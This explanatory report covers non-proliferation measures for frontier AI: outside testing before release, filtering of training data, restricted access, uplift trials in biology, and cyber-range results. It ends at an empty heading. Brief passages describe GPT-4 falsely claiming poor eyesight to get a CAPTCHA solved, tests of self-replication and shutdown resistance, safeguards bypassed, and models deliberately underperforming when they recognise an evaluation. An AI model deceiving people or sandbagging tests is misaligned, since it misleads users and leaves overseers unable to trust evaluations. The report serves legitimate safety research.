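# Non-proliferation measures for frontier AI models: outside testing before release, filtered training data and restricted access

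## What it means to stop an AI capability from spreading

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous AI capability from spreading to people who would misuse it. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and AI researchers were using it for their own field by 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes limiting the creation, deployment and proliferation of systems that could cause extreme harm as a central goal of governance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists rapid proliferation among the problems that make the most advanced models hard to regulate, along with unpredicted abilities and the difficulty of preventing misuse after release.

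Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They can write code, summarise research and answer questions on almost any subject. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. Three measures might keep these models' most harmful abilities from spreading. Organisations other than the developer can test a model before release (outside evaluation). The developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, and can limit who uses the finished model and for what. Biosecurity researchers were already asking for such measures in 2023. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) recommended third-party evaluation before release and access that depends on who the user is.

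### From training data to users

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. In the first, developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them. They drop duplicates, reduce harmful content and, if they choose, remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Pretraining data filtering happens at this stage, before the model exists.

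The developer then pretrains the model by feeding the data through a neural network, a program made of many small processing units in layers. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between the units. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the weights contain everything the model has learned, useful or hazardous.

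Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of data, or through rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. It needs far less computing than pretraining, and developers use it to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Outside evaluation usually comes near the end of this stage, when the model is nearly finished but not yet available to the public. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to start earlier, on weaker precursors of the model and at intervals during training, so that a bad result could delay or stop the training run.

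Next the developer builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. A system can also include a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. The developer then releases the model, either by offering a service or by publishing the weights as a file to download. People reach a service through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other software. Limits on access apply at these last steps, and the developer of a service can still monitor use and change the system after release.

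Filtering training data changes what a model's weights contain. Restricting access leaves the weights unchanged but limits who can reach them, which works only while they stay on machines that the developer or a trusted host controls. Testing protects people only if someone acts on the result by delaying the release, adding safeguards or narrowing access.

### Open and closed weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through models that customers may fine-tune on the developer's servers, to models whose weights, data and code are all public without restriction. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, though people often call any downloadable model "open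 source".

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this irreversibility as one of the defining features of the problem.

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the host controls, so the host can add a filter, replace the model for all users at once, suspend an account or switch the service off. Downloaded weights are stored on someone else's disk, and requests to the model don't go through the developer, who therefore cannot see misuse, trace it or force anyone to install a corrected version. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier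 to casual misusers. A takedown does not stop a determined person from finding a copy that was saved earlier.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models, such as content filters, as trivial to disable, and further fine-tuning can undo a model's trained refusals. A model's tamper resistance is how much data, computing power and skill this takes. Once one person has altered a copy, many others can use it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so at the frontier this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Amateurs with a laptop are a lesser concern, at least until smaller models catch up.

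Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers need direct access to them for some work on how models function internally. Hospitals or firms with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, speakers of smaller languages can adapt it, and security teams can use it without depending on a handful of suppliers. Publishing weights can also serve national strategy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Mistral AI, the leading French developer, whose commitment to open weights fits France's aim of sovereignty in AI.

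A capability can spread even when a developer keeps its model's weights closed. Thieves could steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, even if the stronger model is closed. Some researchers have produced highly capable models through this method, called distillation, with as few as 1,000 examples. Other companies also catch up. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year, and in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* put it at only several months. These estimates cover general capability and are based largely on benchmarks, so the lag for a particular hazardous skill could be shorter or longer.

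### Dangerous capabilities and uplift

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could give substantial help in causing severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and deception. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, they treated a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused them or the model itself behaved badly. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them.

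A model's knowledge of a fact about viruses adds no danger if the same fact is in a library. Uplift accounts for this by measuring how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools available without it. An uplift study gives one group the model and another only existing tools, such as the internet, and compares their results. In a hypothetical study, if 10 of 100 novices can draw up a workable plan using a search engine, and 25 of 100 can when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

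How much help a model appears to give depends largely on what it is compared with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published policies by an organisation that itself tests models, quotes several definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices relative to the tools of 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, that baseline moves, because help that a rival's model already offers is no longer unique. Meta's approach is close to what specialists call marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a rival's free model already gets 24 of those 100 novices to a workable plan and the new one raises that to 25, its release looks harmless.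 But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can compound over successive releases into a substantial total, even when each looks acceptable.

The user's starting skill also matters. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set separate thresholds for significant help to people with a basic technical background and substantial help to a state weapons programme with expert teams. A model could reach one threshold and fall well short of the other.

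Work on stopping the spread of AI capabilities focuses mainly on biological weapons and cyber attack. Of the twelve policies in METR's review, eleven cover biological weapons or biochemical misuse and ten cover cyber attack, while an eleventh mentions malware. Sandbrink argued that AI could raise the danger of biological weapons more than that of chemical ones, because chemical agents do not spread from person to person, and that lack of knowledge and skill had held back earlier attempts by small groups. A language model provides advice, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. How far those obstacles hold is uncertain, but in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Cyber attack has fewer physical steps, since the model's output can itself be the weapon. Bengio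 and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same capability to find and repair flaws, so restricting it may also hinder them.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that frontier AI does resemble nuclear technology. (IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency and NPT for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. By Belfield's count, the chip supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. Each sensitive good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between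 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Belfield proposed that only states with certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import the best chips. As with nuclear technology, a few misusers could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a control that stops most of them may still fail.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation. They write that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI, they argue, has no such physical bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and rivals, especially states, can match the frontier within months. They add that nobody had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas new digital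 technologies would keep renewing the demand for controls.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Belfield's argument relies on the scarcity of chips, which constrains developers while they are training a model. The comparison with uranium is much weaker after training, because each new bomb needs more uranium, while copying a model takes only disk space and leaves the original intact. Some dependence on hardware remains, since the largest models need a lot of computing power to run. Belfield also said that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that distillation and decentralised training have made many projects less dependent on large, central computing facilities. However, frontier models still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

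### Three aims

Writers on non-proliferation often treat three aims as one: keeping a capability from criminals and terrorists, keeping it from rival states, and delaying its spread while others build defences. Belfield, for instance, fears that malicious actors will gain cyber and biological weapons, but proposes import rules for chips, which bind states.

Criminals and terrorists cannot train a frontier model and must use someone else's, so their access to hazardous knowledge depends on whether that model contains it, whether a test found it and whether the service admits them. A rival state with money, engineers and laboratories can build its own model, so a list of approved customers does little to stop it. The tools against such a state are export controls on chips and protection of model weights from spies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the American chip controls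 as a modest intervention, but a far less effective one when the purpose is to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible.

A more modest aim is to delay the spread of a capability, on the assumption that it will spread eventually. The value of the delay depends on how many months defenders gain and whether they use them, for example to repair software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan have doubts about how long restriction can last, but they accept that evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

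Outside testing, data filtering and restricted access serve mainly to keep capabilities from criminals and terrorists and to gain time, and most of the cases from 2023 to 2026 concern those two aims. A measure can fail at the first and still achieve the second. If a company gives only selected users access to a model that is expert at finding software flaws, and an open-weight model matches it six months later, criminals can then get the capability. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, depending on how many flaws defenders repaired in those six months.

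## A 2023 proposal to keep language models from aiding biological attacks

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote his paper in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The paper proposed combining all three measures. Governments would require outside evaluation before release. Developers who expected this evaluation would have a reason to reduce dangerous capabilities during development, for instance by removing some dual-use documents (scientific texts useful for both legitimate research and causing harm) from the training data. Users could use the most powerful models only through structured access, a controlled service rather than a downloadable file.

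Most of the plan depends on the test. Developers could use filtering, refusal training and classifiers to pass it, and structured access stops users from undoing these safeguards afterwards. Sandbrink wanted to keep the details of the test questions from the public, since anyone who knew them could work around them. He also suggested that developers track suspicious activity across a series of requests, not just within each one.

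### Language models and design tools

Sandbrink distinguished between two kinds of AI. Language models such as GPT-4 learn mainly from text and can explain, advise and troubleshoot. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents.

In his view, language models mainly widen access to existing knowledge. He drew on the history of failed weapons programmes, including those of al-Qaeda and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in the 1990s. Both groups had trained scientists, but gaps in the scientists' knowledge and skills held them back. A language model that answered their questions might have filled some of those gaps and made success look more likely. Perceived chances of success matter because al-Qaeda began its serious biological work only after American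 officials had talked publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. A model could therefore lead to more attempts even if its advice were mediocre.

Biological design tools could eventually help a skilled team make an agent more harmful than any found in nature, or one predictable enough to interest a state. Sandbrink considered this risk less well defined and mostly still some way off.

His remedies depend on who builds each kind of tool and who would misuse it. A few rich companies train the leading language models, and less capable users gain the most from them, so controls on access to the companies' services could work. Universities and companies publish most design tools openly, and the dangerous users are experts who already have legitimate access or can get around restrictions. To stop them, he emphasized intelligence work, norms against biological weapons and screening orders for synthetic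 DNA more than structured access, which he proposed for only a subset of tools. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a November 2026 digest by Homeland Security News Wire. Other researchers would restrict data instead, and in February 2026 more than 100 of them backed limits on public access to a narrow band of new pathogen data, as reported in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

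Sandbrink expected the distinction between language models and biological design tools to blur. A language model can operate a design tool for someone who could not use it alone, which would allow many more people to cause the greater harm that design tools make possible.

### Four premises

The case for restricting language models depends on access controls stopping the right people, but the controls are best suited to stopping amateurs, who are the least likely to succeed anyway. Sandbrink argued that moderately skilled individuals and groups tend to be opportunistic and are unlikely to get past a control. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, made a similar distinction in its biosecurity strategy. It said that cutting off materials and information may disrupt a lone individual, while a well-funded group or state is more likely to respond to higher costs or the risk of getting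 caught. These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the effects they describe. Sandbrink's own cases also include trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo's lead researcher had a doctorate in virology, and al-Qaeda's was a microbiologist. People like that might pass a credential check, and they could gain more than a beginner from help in a neighbouring field.

The plan also assumes that few developers can build such models. This was true of the frontier in 2023 because training was expensive. But Sandbrink noted that open alternatives were "often only a few months behind", which weakens a plan that relies on a handful of companies. If one capable developer publishes its weights, the other developers' restrictions only delay access to these capabilities. He recognised this and called for developers not to open-source powerful language models at all. That is a much more demanding condition,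 because every developer near the frontier has to comply, including those in other countries. The assumption hardly holds for design tools, since a relatively lightweight model trained further on detailed biological data can do serious design work, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November 2026.

Sandbrink thought the public would lose very little from these restrictions, because ordinary users do not need a chatbot that can suggest avenues for misuse or give instructions for dual-use experiments. That seems right for the hazardous answers themselves, but his premise leaves out the loss of harmless answers that a classifier blocks along with them, and he left open where to draw the line. In June 2026 an anonymous biologist complained, in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked questions about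 personal health and undergraduate coursework. This is one hostile account, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

Sandbrink accepted that a uniform restriction would harm scientists' work. Influenza researchers, for example, need dual-use methods to improve vaccines. He therefore wanted differentiated access, modelled on DNA synthesis companies, which check both the customer and the order. Researchers would prove their identity and show that someone had reviewed the safety of the planned experiment. He worried that companies might find it harder to check the credentials of researchers outside the main Western institutions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also argued in 2025 that a virologist at a known university should get access but someone who had just opened an account should not, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking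 Bioweapon Safety Concerns*.

Differentiated access is hard to combine with filtered training data, because even a vetted scientist cannot get hazardous knowledge from a model that never learned it. The proposal seems to need two models, a general one without that knowledge and a scientific one that has it but is available only to vetted users.

A small comparison from September 2026 is relevant to several of these premises. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher described asking several models about a technique for preparing clinical samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight models all answered. A molecular biologist gave the best answers, from two of the open-weight models, 85%, and gave the older Claude Opus 5 75%. This is only anecdotal evidence about answer quality, since there was one question and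 one judge, who knew the field but also knew about the complaint. Still, the restriction prevented a legitimate user from getting an answer that anyone else could have got from an open model.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offered a more general test for when to restrict AI capabilities, three months before Sandbrink's paper. They regard such restrictions as blunt, because a developer who blocks a request usually cannot tell what the person would have done with the answer. Societies mostly deal with deliberate harm later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit. They argue that restricting a capability is warranted when those later measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be targeted so that it mostly spares legitimate use.

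One of their everyday examples is the geofence, software that makes a drone stop and hover at the edge of a forbidden area. A geofence around an airport meets the conditions fairly well because a fine does not undo a collision, the harm could be great, and most people have no reason to fly a drone there.

Anderljung and Hazell also give a formula for the trade-off. It divides the total harm of misuse by the total value of legitimate use, then multiplies the result by how many times more the restriction reduces misuse than use. In an invented example, 1,000 drone flights a year head for the airport, and 10 of the pilots intend to disrupt air traffic. Photographers and roof inspectors fly the other 990. Each ordinary flight provides 1 unit of value, and each disruptive flight does 200 units of harm. A fence that stops 9 of the 10 disruptive flights and all 990 ordinary ones prevents 1,800 units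 of harm and destroys 990 units of value, a ratio of about 1.8. If approved operators can unlock the fence, and it then stops only 99 ordinary flights, the ratio rises to about 18. This increase shows why differentiated access matters so much to the case for restriction.

Very few people would try to use a model to build biological weapons, but the possible harm is enormous, so the estimated benefit of restricting access depends heavily on guesses about both. It also depends on uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of success. Even a restriction that blocks only misusers prevents harm only if at least one of them would have succeeded with the model and failed without it.

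### What novices did with a model in the laboratory

Sandbrink had little evidence in 2023 that language models would help people plan biological attacks, and the first studies did not support him. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) describe two small studies that found no statistically significant improvement in attack planning when people used 2023 models rather than a search engine. They warn against treating such early results as a forecast.

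Models then improved quickly on written tests. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

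Whether any of this helped in a laboratory was a separate question, as one of the researchers who set out to test it wrote in a post for METR (2026). Their trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was the largest of its kind so far. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked without coaching for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

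Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The model group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The model group also got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

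The headline comparison is weak evidence of no effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The pooled estimate is more useful, mainly because its upper end makes a very large boost from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for beginners with eight weeks. The trial did not cover buying materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

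How far the result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, better advice would help only to a limited extent. Both groups did rate YouTube as more useful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models' frequent bad advice was another cause. One task began with a design choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable design, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to up to 41%. They also report that 2026 models no longer make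 several of the earlier models' mistakes.

That is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but as of November 2026, no comparable laboratory trial seems to have tested this prediction with 2026 models.

Specialists disagree about how much such a trial would matter. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. Olvera makes the opposing case in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in a row. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is below 1%, and help with a few steps leaves it low. The arithmetic is right, but it also shows that help with every step would matter much more. Raising three of the seven steps to 70% lifts the overall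 chance only to about 2%, while raising all seven lifts it to about 8%, a tenfold increase. The disagreement therefore depends on whether models help only with planning or with the bench work too, and the 2025 trial is too small to settle it.

### The developers' thresholds

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without waiting for laboratory proof. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading models as reaching its "High" threshold in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they meaningfully help novices. A model can therefore count as "High" because nobody has shown that it falls below the threshold. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to GPT-5, which OpenAI put in this category, only during the trial's last two weeks.

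Anthropic's higher threshold covers help given to people who already have expertise, and the trial excluded such people. To test Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the company gave biologists with doctorates a written planning exercise. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. These biologists are more like the scientists in Sandbrink's historical cases than the Active Site volunteers are. Nobody appears to have run a public trial of what such people can do with a model in a laboratory.

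## Outside testing before release: from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose that planning exercise, ran it on its own model and interpreted the score. In an outside evaluation, a government institute or a private evaluator runs at least the tests themselves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists three jobs that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees for outsiders: checking that the developer's own tests are sound, testing its safety claims with independent methods, and supplying skills or staff that it lacks.

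### How an evaluation runs

Outside evaluators need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so the two sides first agree on which version the evaluators get, for how long, and what they may publish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), these agreements are typically one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can use them to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

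The agreement also fixes how far evaluators can see into the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.
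- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole network to inspection and lets evaluators fine-tune the model.

If a model answers a virology question poorly, an evaluator with black-box access can only rephrase the question and try again. With grey-box access, she can check whether the right answer was a close second in the model's probabilities. With white-box access, she can fine-tune the model on related material and see whether the ability appears.

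Evaluators also need to know which safeguards are switched on. A developer can turn off classifiers and monitoring, and can supply a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want all of these safeguards removed when measuring what the model could do for someone who got around them, but left in place when testing the safeguards themselves. Testing only the public product after release is a poor substitute. Charnock and colleagues point out that its safeguards can hide the model's real ability, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too little data for reliable statistics.

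Developers give outside evaluators between less than a week and more than 20 business days to test a model before release. Evaluators use the time to repair faulty tests, repeat runs and write new tasks when a result surprises them. They work faster if the developer also shares its own test results and details of the training data and safeguards.

Next, evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about. In cyber security, the usual short test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which an attack on a simulated network takes many steps. In biology, evaluators rely mostly on written questions and planning exercises because they can't safely test the harm itself.

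A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. They vary the instructions, give the model tools, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work through a long task step by step. They also decide how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. If they set this limit too low, a capable model can fail because it runs out of tokens.

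Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge is easy, because the model either finds the flag or does not. On a cyber range, evaluators can also count the steps the model completes, while a written plan has to be graded by experts. Evaluators compare the scores with those of earlier models and, where possible, of people. The developer gets the full findings, and the public may get a summary. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer alone decides whether the findings change the release.

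### From one non-profit to government institutes

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions. ARC tested whether the model, with a few simple tools, could gather money and computing power, copy itself and keep people from shutting it down. It found GPT-4 ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise the model, with some help from a researcher, got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA after falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary in its system card, the public account of the model's testing. ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. The tests also covered only a model acting on its own, so they provide little evidence about what GPT-4 could do for a human attacker.

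The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but did not publish the results until November, about four weeks after the release. The tests covered biology, cyber attack, software development and the model's safeguards. The model solved roughly a third of the American institute's hacking challenges and roughly a third of the British institute's apprentice-level ones, close to the scores of the best models available for comparison. Publicly known techniques got past its built-in safeguards in most cases.

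The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and experts from other government agencies can take part. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

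By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading unreleased models. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or what they found, so the figure is better evidence that CAISI had access to models than that its evaluations had any influence.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The British body, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has published far more about one model it tested, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected users. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a harder test, because real attacks chain together dozens of steps that capture-the-flag tasks test one at a time.

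For that test the institute had built a range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised them.

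The range was easier to attack than a real, well-run network because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has been given network access. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

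The institute later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are not many. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, its two ends are

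(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Three successes in ten give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. These intervals overlap widely, although that alone does not rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly, and it shows that if the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The completion counts on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. Its success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case.

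For non-proliferation, the question is often whether a model can do something at all, and a single success can show that it can. Failure is much harder to interpret, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28% by the same formula. An attacker may also have many tries. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, if no defender noticed the earlier failures.

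### Whether a result has changed a release

No public account seems to show that an outside evaluator's result delayed or stopped a release. The clearest evidence of outside evaluators' influence concerns safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the two institutes' work "materially improved the security of our systems". This is the developer's own judgement, though Anthropic had little reason to falsely report that outsiders had found weaknesses in its systems.

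UK AISI published its Mythos results after Anthropic had announced the model. Anthropic may have seen them earlier, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did, or whether the results influenced its decision to limit the model's release. The effect of outside testing on releases is hard to judge in general, because a developer can fix a flaw before release without disclosing the test that exposed it.

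### Weaknesses of outside tests

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but in a short evaluation they have little time to follow up on a surprising result. Too little time can cause false alarms as well as missed dangers, since evaluators have fewer chances to find errors in their own tests. A longer evaluation requires developers to assign staff to supervise it and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think standard terms and a dedicated contact person would reduce these burdens.

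UK AISI's results for the newer Mythos checkpoint show that a model can change noticeably between the first test and the final product. Even if an early version is tested for longer, someone has to test the model again near release.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. A developer can refuse access except where Executive Order 14409 or the laws on audits require it, and a private evaluator that relies on fees has a reason to avoid offending its clients. Government institutes still need access, even though they don't rely on fees. Charnock and colleagues find it encouraging that companies often accept outside tests without a legal duty, but these companies can also stop doing so. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people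 who move between the companies and the auditors. They also want payment models that do not leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit.

Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. UK AISI estimates a model's cyber "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. How much better is unclear, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

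AISI measured this with a deliberately low budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it keeps so that it can compare models over the years. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Results under the cap therefore understate what an attacker with more money could get from the model. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which should help until models become too capable for those as well.

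A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It might then refuse harmful requests more often than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is more serious in a test of dangerous capabilities, because the low score would look like inability. Access to the chain of thought can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or poor effort from a real limit, and fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities. Neither method is conclusive, since models do not write out everything that affects their answers. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but this caused other problems in 2026.

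### Levels of access and assurance

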